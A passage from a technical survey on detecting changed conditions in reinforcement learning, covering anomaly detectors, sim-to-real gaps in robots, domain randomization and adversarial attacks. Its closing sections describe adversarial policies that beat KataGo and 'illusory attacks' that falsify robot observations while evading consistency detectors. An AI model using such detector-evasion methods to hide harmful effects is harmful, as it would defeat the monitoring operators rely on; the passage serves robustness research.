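Mittag and colleagues avoid this with matched-time comparison. For every faulty run, they make a normal run with the same random seed and compare the two runs' scores at the same time step. Any rise that comes only from the passage of time therefore appears in both.

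The correction mattered most for a detector that measures how quickly similar stretches of movement diverge. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when early steps were compared with late ones, but 0.539 against the normal twins. PEDM's average fell much less, from 0.935 to 0.874. The divergence detector had also scored 0.812 on completely normal runs whose later steps were labelled as faulty. In the later study, eight of the fifteen detectors reliably "detected" nonexistent faults in this way.

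When a fault acts during the run, the twins diverge once it begins. The faulty lander may crash while its twin lands safely, and the comparison includes such consequences by design.

A deployed robot has no normal twin, but its detector can learn what score is usual at each point in a run. If i is the raw score at step t, and μ(t) and σ(t) are the average and standard deviation at that step in normal runs, the corrected score is

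z(t) = |i − μ(t)| / σ(t)

This correction shortened the average delay by 16 steps in Mittag and colleagues' tests. It relies on runs following a similar timetable, so it would help less with a robot whose tasks vary in length.

### A better average over an easier set

The later study covered six environments: LunarLander, a two-link pendulum called Acrobot, the HalfCheetah runner, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each. They chose the strength of every change without looking at the detectors' results, so they could not pick levels that favoured their own method.

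That method, ACTI, reached an average AUROC of 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM. It learns one model that predicts the next state and another that predicts the previous state from the next one, then checks whether the difference in how well they fit is unusual. The backward model added no measurable benefit. A version with only the forward model did about as well and raised alarms two steps sooner, so the paper recommends the simpler version. Most of the benefit came from averaging the last 20 scores.

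The average of 0.958 covers only four changes: sensor noise, dropout, shifted readings and a stuck actuator. The main comparison included a change only if its strength could be controlled in all six environments. This excluded the two hardest changes from the first study, each of which could not be controlled in this way in four environments.

When readings arrived late, a longer delay did not always produce a larger error. In HalfCheetah, for example, the body returns to nearly the same posture with every stride, so a reading one stride old may be almost correct. This probably explains why the measured effect shrank at some longer delays. The change tied to one action failed in LunarLander and the four-legged robot because some policies used the chosen action on too few or too many steps, and in HalfCheetah and the humanoid because it did not produce enough distinct levels of effect.

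The main comparison also excludes enlarged movements, whether sudden or gradual, because strong versions made the simulation of the three walking and running robots unstable. The actuator fault is therefore the only change to the physics in the main comparison.

The results are weaker when limited to the environments where these changes qualified. The best AUROC for late readings was 0.73 in LunarLander and 0.72 in Breakout. For the change tied to one action, the best was 0.65 in Acrobot but 0.90 in Breakout, where PEDM reached only 0.60. Detectors can therefore find such changes in some environments, but no single detector was best everywhere.

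### Noise that leaves the prediction error unchanged

Earlier experiments by Nasvytis and colleagues exposed a gap in prediction-based detection. They tested what happens when sensor noise stops being independent at each step and becomes correlated over time, while its typical size stays the same.

In the simplest test, the observation was only noise. PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50 on two kinds of correlation, no better than guessing. Independent noise cannot be predicted, so PEDM's prediction error was the noise itself, and the correlation did not change the noise's typical size.

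PEDM did little better in complete control tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected the observations and 0.57 when it disturbed the state. On a simulated arm called Reacher, it scored 0.81 to 0.87 when each observation error depended on the one just before it, but about 0.50 when each error depended on the one two steps back.

DEXTER, the detector that Nasvytis and colleagues proposed, treats the readings as time series. It calculates hundreds of features, including the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, from the last ten steps of each sensor. An isolation forest then scores the features. It repeatedly splits the training data at random values, and a point that is isolated after only a few splits counts as unusual. DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 30 of 32 tests with correlated noise.

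A version that adds up DEXTER's scores over time needed about 20 steps to detect the simpler correlation in the noise-only test, with a target of one false alarm per 100 normal episodes. That is a little over twice as many steps as an ideal detector would need if the correlation was 0.95.

A detector may not need hundreds of features. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) used only the average of the window and the similarity of its last reading to the others. Its detector matched or beat DEXTER in 17 of 24 tests with correlated noise, and trained in about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. The paper leaves open why this works without measuring correlation directly, but the average is a plausible explanation. When ten errors of size σ are independent, they mostly cancel, and their average is typically 0.32σ. With a correlation of 0.95 from one step to the next, they mostly point the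 same way, so their average is typically 0.92σ, nearly three times as large, even though no single reading looks larger than before.

PEDM remains useful for other changes. When Nasvytis and colleagues severely changed the forces, masses or commands in a cart-and-pole task, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00 and DEXTER between 0.55 and 0.71. With minor versions of the same changes, DEXTER did better in four of five cases. They suggest combining the two methods.

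### Faults that never reached the agent

The results in *OOD-RL-Bench* measure how well detectors catch each change, but not how much it harms the agent. The five changes to sensor readings existed only in recordings of healthy flights, so they could not cause a crash. The other four affected the lander while it flew, but Mittag and colleagues do not report how many points the policy lost.

A fault simulated by altering a recording can be harder to detect than the same fault in use. In the one-variable machine from the discussion of sensor faults, a one-step delay nearly tripled the variance of the distance from the target, and these wider swings would appear in the log. Shifting the readings in a healthy recording by one step does not produce the swings, so every reading remains ordinary. The best score of 0.697 for late readings may therefore underestimate how detectable a delay becomes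 once it destabilises a machine.

Tests on altered recordings can also overstate how well a detector that uses commands would catch real sensor faults. A frozen policy without randomness always gives the same command for the same reading. In an altered recording, the logged command still fits the original reading, so a monitor could find the alteration by running the policy on the altered reading and comparing its command with the logged one. A real sensor fault leaves no such mismatch, because the policy acts on the false reading.

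The noise levels in Nasvytis and colleagues' tests do not measure the harm done by the change that detectors had to catch. "Light", "medium" and "strong" noise reduced an agent's return by about 1, 25 and 50 per cent, but that noise was independent and present throughout training. The detectors had to catch a later switch to correlated noise, and the study does not report how that switch affected the return.

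### Harm and visibility in the same runs

Few experiments measure both detection and performance for the same change and the same agent. Boult and colleagues' test with flying balls did, and detection was faster at the levels with lower scores. In *Beyond Reward*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) compared a reward monitor with one that uses only observations and actions. They trained 21 agents to run in HalfCheetah, froze them and applied eight disturbances to each: three levels of action noise, two levels of observation noise, two levels of outside force and a 10 per cent increase in gravity.

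Their monitor divides the recent data into coarse bins and calculates

P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

Here H measures how unpredictable the observations S, the actions A and the next observations S′ are. The numerator I measures how much the present observation and action together reveal about the next observation. P cannot exceed 0.5, and it averaged 0.33 in normal operation. The monitor raises an alarm if P or one of three related measures moves more than three standard deviations from its normal value.

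The first monitor raised an alarm in 89.3 per cent of the 168 trials, compared with 44.0 per cent for the same rule applied to reward. In at least 76 trials, the first monitor detected a deviation that the reward monitor missed. With weak observation noise, for example, the policy could keep its reward within the normal range while the relation between successive readings changed. The first monitor's median delay was 42 windows (about two episodes), compared with 184 windows (about nine episodes) for the reward monitor.

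These rates probably include many false alarms. Each trial continued for 36,000 steps after the disturbance, or 120 separate windows of 300 steps. If a measure follows a bell curve, it has a 28 per cent chance of leaving its three-standard-deviation range at least once in 120 windows, even without a disturbance. For four independent measures, the chance that at least one does so is 73 per cent. The four measures here are related, which lowers the figure, but the actual windows overlapped, which raises it. Hafez and colleagues report no test on undisturbed runs to measure the false-alarm rate. They also combine all eight disturbances in their detection rates, which therefore don't show which disturbances did much harm with little warning.

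We can use the one-variable machine to make the comparison that these experiments lack. Suppose random pushes with a standard deviation of 1 act on the machine, and we make each fault just strong enough to double the average squared distance from the target. An ideal detector has a log of the readings and commands, knows what fault to look for, and is allowed one false alarm per 10,000 steps.

| Fault | Strength that doubles the squared distance | Steps to detect it |
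|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor noise | standard deviation of 1.43 | about 6 |
| Steady outside push | 0.65 | about 43 |
| Weak actuator | 48% of normal strength | about 59 |
| Constant sensor bias | 0.94 | about 2,100 |
| Correlated sensor noise, φ = 0.95 | standard deviation of 0.96 | about 3,100 |

All five changes do the same harm, but the slowest to detect takes about 500 times as long to catch as the fastest. A steady push c moves the average prediction error from 0 to c, which supplies c²/2 of evidence per step. A sensor bias b moves the average prediction error by only 0.1b and supplies only 0.005b² of evidence per step, because the false reading changes almost as the normal dynamics predict. Correlated noise is hard to detect for a similar reason: each error persists long enough for the policy to act on it as though it were real.

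The order depends on this machine and its log. For example, a second position sensor could reveal the bias much sooner. But this case shows that a detector's high score on independent noise is no evidence that it will detect slow sensor drift.

### Alarms tied to loss

An unfamiliar observation may not require any action, and operators who receive many harmless alarms may start to ignore them. Some detectors therefore raise an alarm only when the agent's performance gets worse. In *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and Majumdar (2021) train a policy with a guaranteed limit on how poorly it performs on average under training conditions. If its average performance in new trials is worse than that limit by more than chance can explain, conditions have probably changed for the worse.

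Suppose a gripper is guaranteed to fail in at most 10 per cent of attempts on average. With costs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that n independent trials exceed the guarantee by an amount g:

chance ≤ e^(−2ng²)

If the gripper fails in 6 of 10 attempts, then g is 0.5 and the chance is at most 0.7 per cent, so ten attempts are enough to detect a loss this large. If the failure rate is only 15 per cent, the formula requires 1,000 attempts for equally strong evidence. The guarantee in this example also has a small probability of being wrong, which the operator has to add to the chance of a false alarm.

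The formula also assumes that the operator decides in advance when to check. Someone who checks fresh data every day at a 5 per cent error rate has a 99 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days. In *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) solve this problem for prediction models in general. They use confidence sequences, which are ranges that have a chosen probability of containing the true average loss at all times simultaneously. Their monitor raises an alarm only when the bottom of the range for current loss exceeds the top of the range for loss before deployment by more than a tolerance that the operator sets. It can check after every new result without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm.

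Unlike Greenberg and Mannor's reward test, which checks for any deterioration, this method lets the operator ignore small losses. But the monitor needs data on the true outcomes of at least some cases, perhaps after a delay, and it can raise an alarm only once losses have accumulated. An operator could use both kinds of alarm, slowing the robot down and inspecting it when the data are unfamiliar, and stopping it and retraining the policy when a loss is confirmed.

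## Which gaps between simulator and reality make robots fail?

Many robots learn in a simulator, where falls do no damage and thousands of copies can practise at once. When a robot moves from the simulator to the real world, a step called sim-to-real transfer, its motors, sensors, floor and timing all change together. The transfer is a natural experiment in changed conditions, but by itself it doesn't show which change caused a failure. Researchers separate the changes with ablations, removing one ingredient from training, such as simulated delay, and testing whether the policy still works on the robot.

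Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulator and the world, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's returns in the two. For the dynamics, they define the reality gap as the average of

D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) )

over the states and actions that occur in reality. T_sim and T_real are the distributions of the next state, and D measures how much they differ, for example by KL divergence. The reality gap therefore corresponds roughly to visibility and the performance gap to harm, except that the performance gap also counts cases where the robot does better in reality.

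Policies can earn high returns in simulation by exploiting the simulator's flaws. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) mentions navigation policies that took shortcuts through space a real robot could not cross. It also cites work from 2022 suggesting that less detailed simulators can lead to better navigation in the real world.

### One policy for many simulators

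Engineers rarely know every property of a robot exactly. Domain randomization deals with this uncertainty by training the policy in many different simulators:

1. Engineers choose which parameters to vary, such as mass, friction, motor strength and delay.
2. They set a range for each parameter.
3. At the start of every episode, the program draws a value from each range, which gives that episode its own simulator.
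4. The learning algorithm trains a single policy on all the episodes.

If ξ stands for the values drawn, training looks for the policy with the highest average return:

max over π of E[ J(π, P_ξ) ]

A robust Markov decision process would judge a policy by its performance under the worst dynamics in the set instead of its average performance. A policy trained for the average may do badly under a rare combination of values if this helps it under common ones.

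*GOTT* (2026) trains robots to handle objects. At each reset, it draws an object's mass from between 0.5 and 3 times its normal value and motor stiffness from between half and double its normal value. The ranges can also grow during training. *DextrAH-RGB* (2024), a grasping system, starts with the robot's friction coefficient fixed at 1 and widens the range until it runs from 0.3 to 1.2.

A policy can cope with this variety by being cautious or by working out which simulator it is in. Suppose the one-variable machine from earlier has an actuator with either half or double the normal strength:

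x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + k u(t), with k = 0.5 or k = 2

A policy without memory must use the same rule for weak and strong actuators. The rule with the best worst case is u = −0.88x. Each step leaves the machine at 66 per cent of its previous distance from the target, on the same side if the actuator is weak and on the other side if it is strong. After five steps, an eighth of the original distance remains. A policy with memory can use the first step to find k. If the machine moves from 1 to 0.66, the actuator must be weak, so the policy switches to u = −2.2x and reaches the target on the second step.

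This works because k stays the same throughout the episode. If the program drew a new k at every step, the policy couldn't use the first step to infer k for the second, so it could only be cautious.

### Removing ingredients from a robot hand's training

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues tested domain randomization on a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI. The hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations.

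The researchers trained five policies in simulation, leaving out different groups of variations, and ran each one ten times on the real hand:

| Left out of training | Median rotations | Trials with more than seven rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 6 of 10 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 | 6 of 10 |
| Variation in physics | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Unmodelled effects | 2 | 1 of 10 |
| All of these | 0 | 0 of 10 |

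"Physics" covers sizes, masses, friction, joint damping, motor gains, joint limits and gravity. The "unmodelled effects" are slack in the motors, delayed and noisy actions, tracking markers that briefly disappear and small random forces on the block. Leaving out either group made the policy much worse, but the groups are too broad to show whether mass mattered more than motor gain, or delay more than slack. Each row covers only one policy, so the difference between 13 and 8.5 could easily be chance.

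Adding sensor noise during training made little difference here because the hand's motion-capture system was very accurate. When cameras tracked the block instead, the readings were noisier, and leaving sensor noise out of training lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5. An ablation therefore measures how much a preparation matters for the robot tested, so a preparation that barely helps one robot can be essential for another.

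Memory also helped. The policy with memory had a median of 13 rotations, compared with 3.5 for one without, although the two were tested at different times. In a simulator without any variation, the two kinds performed equally well. After the policy with memory had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its network's internal state could be used to predict correctly, in 80 per cent of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

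Even with every variation included, the median number of rotations fell from 50 in simulation to 13 on the real hand. Variation also increased the simulated experience needed to learn the task from about 3 years to about 100, and the computing time from 1.5 hours to 50.

### Motors and delays on walking robots

Experiments on legged robots separate the causes of failure more clearly. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to trot. For each version of the training, they produced 100 controllers and ran the three that scored best in simulation on the robot, three times each.

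In the original simulator, motors responded instantly and sensor readings arrived without delay. Controllers trained in it did well in simulation but poorly on the robot, and adding random shoves during training did not fix the problem. The researchers then added a realistic motor model and the delay they had measured on the robot. With both additions, the controllers performed about as well on the robot as in simulation, but with only one, they did not work on the robot.

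The motor model mattered because a real motor's torque stops rising in proportion to the current when the current is high. Before the model was corrected for this, the robot often sank to the ground or could not lift its feet, even though the same controller worked in simulation. The researchers measured the delay by sending a brief pulse to a motor and timing how long the computer running the policy took to receive a report of the movement, which was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds. Such delays can make a controller unstable, as in the earlier example of late readings.

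Giving controllers more measurements widened the gap between simulation and reality. Controllers that received 12 measurements, including the motor angles, scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot than controllers that received four measurements of the body's tilt and rotation. Tan and colleagues suggest that with more measurements, real readings are less likely to resemble those from training. Randomization helped with both sets of measurements. All nine runs with the smaller set and randomization covered more than three metres without a fall.

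Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, found that motor modelling had an even stronger effect on ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot whose motors drive the joints through springs. They compared three motor models. The first assumed that a motor delivers any torque immediately. The second used engineering formulas that the researchers tuned for more than a week. The third was a small neural network that predicts a joint's torque from its recent positions and speeds. Less than four minutes of data was enough to train the network, because all 12 joints supplied data at once.

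Policies trained with either of the first two models fell before completing a step. The policy trained with the network walked, and another policy trained with it ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25 per cent faster than the robot's previous record. In tests with walking policies, the ideal motor model's torque predictions were off by an average of 5.74 newton-metres, about 14 per cent of the motor's maximum torque, compared with 0.97 newton-metres, or about 2 per cent, for the network.

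The same project handled errors in mass with much less effort. The researchers expected their estimates of the robot's inertial properties to be wrong by up to about 20 per cent, so they trained on 30 versions of the robot whose part masses differed from the estimates by up to 15 per cent. The trained policies kept working for three months, even though changes to the robot during that time added about 2 kilograms and included a new drive with a spring three times stiffer. Some large changes to a motor are therefore harmless, although the robot could not walk at all when it was trained with a wrong model of the motor's response.

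### A robot that did not need randomization

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, questioned whether varying the physics was necessary. They trained policies for the four-legged Laikago robot in a single simulator with fixed physics, and the policies worked on the real robot without adjustment. On the robot, the trotting policy carried 10 kilograms of extra weight and tolerated 16 milliseconds of added delay, close to the simulated limits of 9 kilograms and 17 milliseconds. A second gait, pacing, transferred less well, tolerating 20 extra kilograms in simulation but only 8 on the robot.

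These limits were still far larger than the simulator's errors. The manufacturer's figure for body mass is usually within 5 per cent of the true value, and Laikago's own delay was below 4 milliseconds. Minitaur's delay was about four times as long, which may help explain why simulating the delay was essential for Minitaur but unnecessary for Laikago.

Randomization also made trotting slower. Policies trained with varied mass, inertia, motor gain and delay reached 0.9 metres per second, compared with 1.1 for those trained without variation. In most of the tests, randomization did not make policies more robust, even to the properties that had varied in training, but it did help with delay. Policies trained without variation failed once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds, while one trained with delays of up to 20 milliseconds still worked at 32.

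Two design choices made the real robot fail, with or without randomization. Pacing policies that received no measurement of the body's speed often fell sideways. Trotting policies failed when the joint controllers were too stiff. Each joint controller converts the policy's target angle into a torque:

torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

A joint that stops 0.2 radians short of its target receives 8 newton-metres of torque at the researchers' usual gain of k_p = 40, and 32 at k_p = 160. At the higher gain, small errors in when a foot touches the ground produce much larger forces. The robot sometimes kicked a leg backwards because the policy had output a command suited to a foot already on the ground.

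An earlier project with the same model of robot needed further adaptation on the real machine. Xie, Da and colleagues think this was because it used stiff joints and did not measure body speed. They recommend first using simulations to find which parameter errors make a policy fail, and then randomizing only those parameters.

### Learning the gap from real data

Engineers can also reduce the gap by correcting the simulator. In system identification, they record the real robot's movements and search for the masses, gains and other parameters that make the simulator match them best. This works only if some combination of those parameters can describe the real machine. Adjusting the mass, for example, can't reproduce slack in a gear.

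Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, instead learn a correction to the robot's actions. They record a real movement and start the simulated robot from the same state. A second policy then learns what to add to each recorded command so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did:

f_sim(s, a + Δa) ≈ f_real(s, a)

For example, if a real motor delivers only 80 per cent of the simulated force, the correction is Δa = −0.2a. The researchers add this correction to the simulator and continue training the original policy, which learns to command 25 per cent more. They remove the correction before running the policy on the robot, because the real motor is already weak.

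On a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.35 metres tall, the method reduced the average position error from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a movement that was not in the correction's training data. The original policy had already trained with basic domain randomization, so the correction must have supplied something that randomization did not.

Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded movements, but recording them overheated the motors and broke two robots. The researchers therefore used 100 recordings to correct only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage is hard to simulate. Because they chose the ankles in advance, the result does not show that errors in the other 19 joints matter less.

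On the real robot, Gao and colleagues compared their method only with the original policy. They compared it with system identification by training in one simulator and testing in another. On the hardest movements in the Genesis simulator, the original policy's error was 175 millimetres. Further training with identified parameters raised it to 186, while training with the learned correction lowered it to 129. A simulator with the best-fitting parameters can therefore be worse for training than the original simulator, if adjusting those parameters cannot correct the simulator's errors.

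Another approach is to change the robot so that it behaves like the simulator. Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, give each motor a controller that makes it follow the simulator's simple motor model and cancels disturbances such as friction. On a reaching task, a robot arm strayed from the simulated path by an average of 37 millimetres with the factory controller and 2.6 millimetres with the new one. A basic hand-tuned controller reached 4.7 millimetres and matched the simulated speed more closely than the new one did. Much of the improvement therefore did not require the new design. The method cannot make a motor exceed its physical limits.

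### Does mass matter less than motors?

For these walking robots, simulator errors in motors and delays were more harmful than errors in mass. This is partly because engineers can weigh a robot's parts, which keeps the simulator's mass errors small. If a robot carried an unexpected 20-kilogram load, mass errors might be the most harmful.

In some robots, gears reduce the effect of extra weight on the motors. A gear ratio of N divides the load's inertia at the motor by N². The motors in Yamamori and colleagues' arm have a ratio of 99 to 1, which reduces the load's inertia to 1/9,801 of its original value. Extra weight in the gripper barely changes how quickly such a motor speeds up, although the motor needs more torque to hold the weight. Friction and slack inside the gears have a much larger effect. The difference is smaller in robots with low gear ratios.

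Motor limits matter most when a task needs nearly all the available force. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) reports that varying motor torque was especially useful for a two-legged robot that steps up half a metre, where the knee motor can reach its maximum. The same robot would have spare torque on flat ground.

Contact is harder to rank because it includes both surface friction and the way objects touch, deform and separate. Xie, Da and colleagues did not find ground friction to be a significant problem on Laikago, though the timing of foot contact was a problem for the stiff policies. Contact is a larger part of the task for machines that move objects or soil. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), removing variation in either the soil or the obstacles from training reduced success to below 70 per cent, while removing camera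 variation reduced it to about 80 per cent. These tests took place in a simulator, so they measure how much each kind of training variation helped the policy handle simulated changes, not how large the real gaps were.

The ranges that engineers choose show where they expect to be wrong. *SwingBot* (2026) trains a humanoid to swing by its arms, *CTBC* (2025) trains a two-legged robot on wheels to climb obstacles it cannot see, and *Aero Hand Open* (2026) trains a robot hand to turn a cube. The table gives the highest permitted value divided by the lowest:

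| | Robot's own mass or inertia | Surface friction | Motor strength or gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SwingBot* | 1.2 to 1.4 | 5.5 (hook) | 2 |
| *CTBC* | 1.5 | 8 | 1.5 |
| *Aero Hand Open* | 1.2 | 2 (fingertips) | 1.5 |

All three allow more variation in friction than in the robot's own mass. The wheeled robot's friction range is wide partly to make up for a simplified simulation of contact. *SwingBot* and *CTBC* also vary delay, and *CTBC* allows up to 20 milliseconds. A wide range is evidence of uncertainty about the real value, but it isn't evidence that a mismatch would make the robot fail.

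### Gaps outside every range

Domain randomization prepares a policy only for changes that the engineers thought to include. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that the real robot may also lie outside the chosen ranges. Suppose engineers vary ten independent properties, and each range has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value. The chance that all ten ranges do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Wider ranges would raise that chance, but the same paper notes that heavy randomization can produce worse policies than mild randomization.

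Varying a simulator's settings over wider ranges does not help with a property that was left out. OpenAI's robot hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row with a ball. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not varied any of the simulator's settings for rolling. With a block, the hand sometimes failed for a different reason, when the block's edge caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have.

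A policy with memory can mistake a property missing from the simulator for one it was trained on. Suppose the one-variable machine has a normal actuator (k = 1) but is under a steady push of 0.44. From a distance of 1, the first step again takes it to 0.66, exactly as a weak actuator would. If the policy then treats the actuator as weak and keeps using u = −2.2x, the machine swings back and forth, and the swings grow by 10 per cent per step. The cautious policy without memory would settle 0.56 from the target. Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's hand, which sometimes dropped the block soon after a trial began. The researchers suggest that the policy may have misjudged some property of its surroundings.

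A property can also be listed as randomized without varying in training. In *Aero Hand Open*, the program drew random values for the cube's friction and mass but overwrote both before using them, so every training episode had the same friction of 0.3 and the same mass of 69.2 grams. The researchers found the error and reported both properties as fixed. Otherwise, readers would have thought the hand had learned to handle changes in friction and mass.

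These omissions bias the evidence from ablations. Researchers can remove an ingredient only if they have already added it, so ablation studies rank only known gaps. By the time delay appears in a ranking, engineers know how to measure it and train for it, so a gap that nobody has listed may do more harm on the next robot.

Replaying a real robot's commands in the simulator can reveal some gaps that nobody has listed, because the simulated robot drifts from the recorded path whatever the cause. When Gao and colleagues replayed movements from one simulator in another, the average position error grew from about 20 millimetres after a quarter of a second to 81 millimetres after one second. With the best-fitting physical parameters, the one-second error was still 78 millimetres, which suggests that the main difference was not in those parameters. However, a replay has no feedback, so it also shows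 errors that a working policy would correct. It also covers only movements the robot has already made, so it can't test how well the simulator models walking on ice if the robot has never done so.

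## Is a change chosen by an adversary worse than an accident?

The screw hole in OpenAI's robot hand occasionally caught the block by accident. An attacker could look for such a weakness and trigger it every time. The same flaw would then do far more harm, because the attacker rather than chance would decide when the hand failed.

### Why random errors mostly miss

Suppose a policy chooses its action by adding up 100 sensor readings, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If every reading has an independent random error of about 0.1, most of the errors cancel and the action is typically off by 0.1. If an attacker instead picks the sign of each error to match its weight, all 100 errors shift the action in the same direction and it is off by 1.

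In general, if w is the list of weights and the errors have a combined length of ε, the change in the action is

- at most ε‖w‖ if someone chooses the direction of the errors
- typically ε‖w‖/√n if the direction is random among n readings

The attacker's advantage is therefore about √n for n readings, or roughly 4 for HalfCheetah's 17 readings and 84 for a camera image of 84 by 84 pixels. A neural network behaves much like a simple sum for small errors, and the harm from a false reading depends on how far it shifts the action.

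An attacker's advantage over accident shrinks if accidental errors are not independent. A turned camera shifts the whole image at once, and a voltage drop can push many readings the same way. Accidental errors can also persist over time. In the one-variable machine from earlier, an attacker who can falsify each reading by a limited amount does the most harm by keeping the error constant, and a badly calibrated sensor also produces a constant error.

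### Random and chosen errors on one robot

Gu and colleagues compared adversarial errors with random ones on a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO. In one condition, a language model received a description of the task and the robot's current state and reward, then supplied a false state for the policy to act on. In the other, a program drew the errors at random. Both kinds of error stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, and the language model's errors lowered the return more.

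This doesn't show how much the choice of direction contributed, because errors within the same range can differ in size. The random errors averaged 0.5, so a model that always chose 0.8 would have added 60 per cent more error without any targeting. The random errors were also all positive, so they were largely a constant offset, which is usually worse than noise centred on zero. But nobody had trained the language model to attack this policy, and a trained attacker might do more harm.

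In 2013, researchers found that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong label, and by 2017 others had applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Later attackers were trained by trial and error to find the false readings that most reduced a policy's return. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) tested one on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With each falsification limited to about 5 per cent of the largest normal reading, the average return fell from 958 to 144, although the results varied widely.

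### Losing at Go to a weak player

An opponent is also part of an agent's environment. After a Go program places a stone, the opponent's reply determines the next position, so a new opponent changes the dynamics even though the board and rules stay the same.

KataGo, a freely available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

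The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, by tricking it into ending the game too early. A hand-written rule stopped this completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97 per cent of games against the original KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play well above human level. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 36 of 50 games.

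The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It otherwise plays so poorly that amateurs beat it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. A monitor that relied on this estimate would have raised the alarm too late to save the game. Because the losses are large, someone could detect the problem from the results of a few games, but KataGo would already have lost those games.

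Humans could also exploit the weakness, and other programs shared it. A Go expert among the researchers learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have used the strategy against several other strong programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already started using positions with rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games, and the researchers first attacked the resulting versions. They then put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which it and an adversary took turns training against each other. Finally, they trained a new program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness.

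| Program | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | new attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on more attacks, May 2024 | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | last adversary of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
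| Nine rounds of training | separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on but not against all new ones. Most of the new attacks still used a ring, but changed its size or the stones inside it. People found these variants no harder to defend against, so KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule. The transformer also lost, so the original type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which the opponent always plays the same way as the program. The opponent's style would then have varied too little during training, just as the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

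### Attacks that leave the readings normal

Many attacks on sensors are easy to detect because the false readings do not follow from one another, so a cart may seem to jump sideways. Franzmeyer and colleagues built a detector that predicts each observation from the previous observation and action, and set it to flag about 3 per cent of normal episodes. It flagged nearly all episodes with the older attacks.

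They then defined a perfect illusory attack, in which the agent's observations and actions have exactly the same distribution as in normal operation while the true states and rewards differ. By definition, a log of observations and actions contains no evidence of such an attack, as with the mirrored camera and swapped starting sides. More importantly, they showed that such attacks exist by constructing one for each of four simulated tasks. They also proved that some environments allow no perfect attack.

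A second version allows small inconsistencies in exchange for more harm. The results for Hopper were:

| Attack | Average return | Episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 958 | 2.8% |
| Older attack, larger limit | −762 | 95.6% |
| Nearly consistent attack, same limit | −261 | 1.6% |
| Perfect illusory attack | 679 | 3.1% |

Staying hidden reduced the harm here, and the perfect attack reduced Hopper's return by only 29 per cent. The researchers suggest this is because Hopper's foot moves in much the same way whatever it observes. In HalfCheetah, however, the perfect attack reduced the return from 2,595 to 6. This detector rarely found the nearly consistent attack, but a better one might.

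People also had difficulty detecting nearly consistent attacks. Ten participants watched short videos of a pole on a cart and a pendulum, and judged whether each system was the same as one they had seen before. They said it was different in more than 80 per cent of the videos with older attacks, but in only 32 per cent of those with nearly consistent attacks and 34 per cent of those with no attack.

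The one-variable machine shows how harm can grow without any sign in the readings. Let the sensor report y = x + e, where e is the false part. From the machine's dynamics,

y(t+1) = 1.1 y(t) + u(t) + [e(t+1) − 1.1 e(t)]

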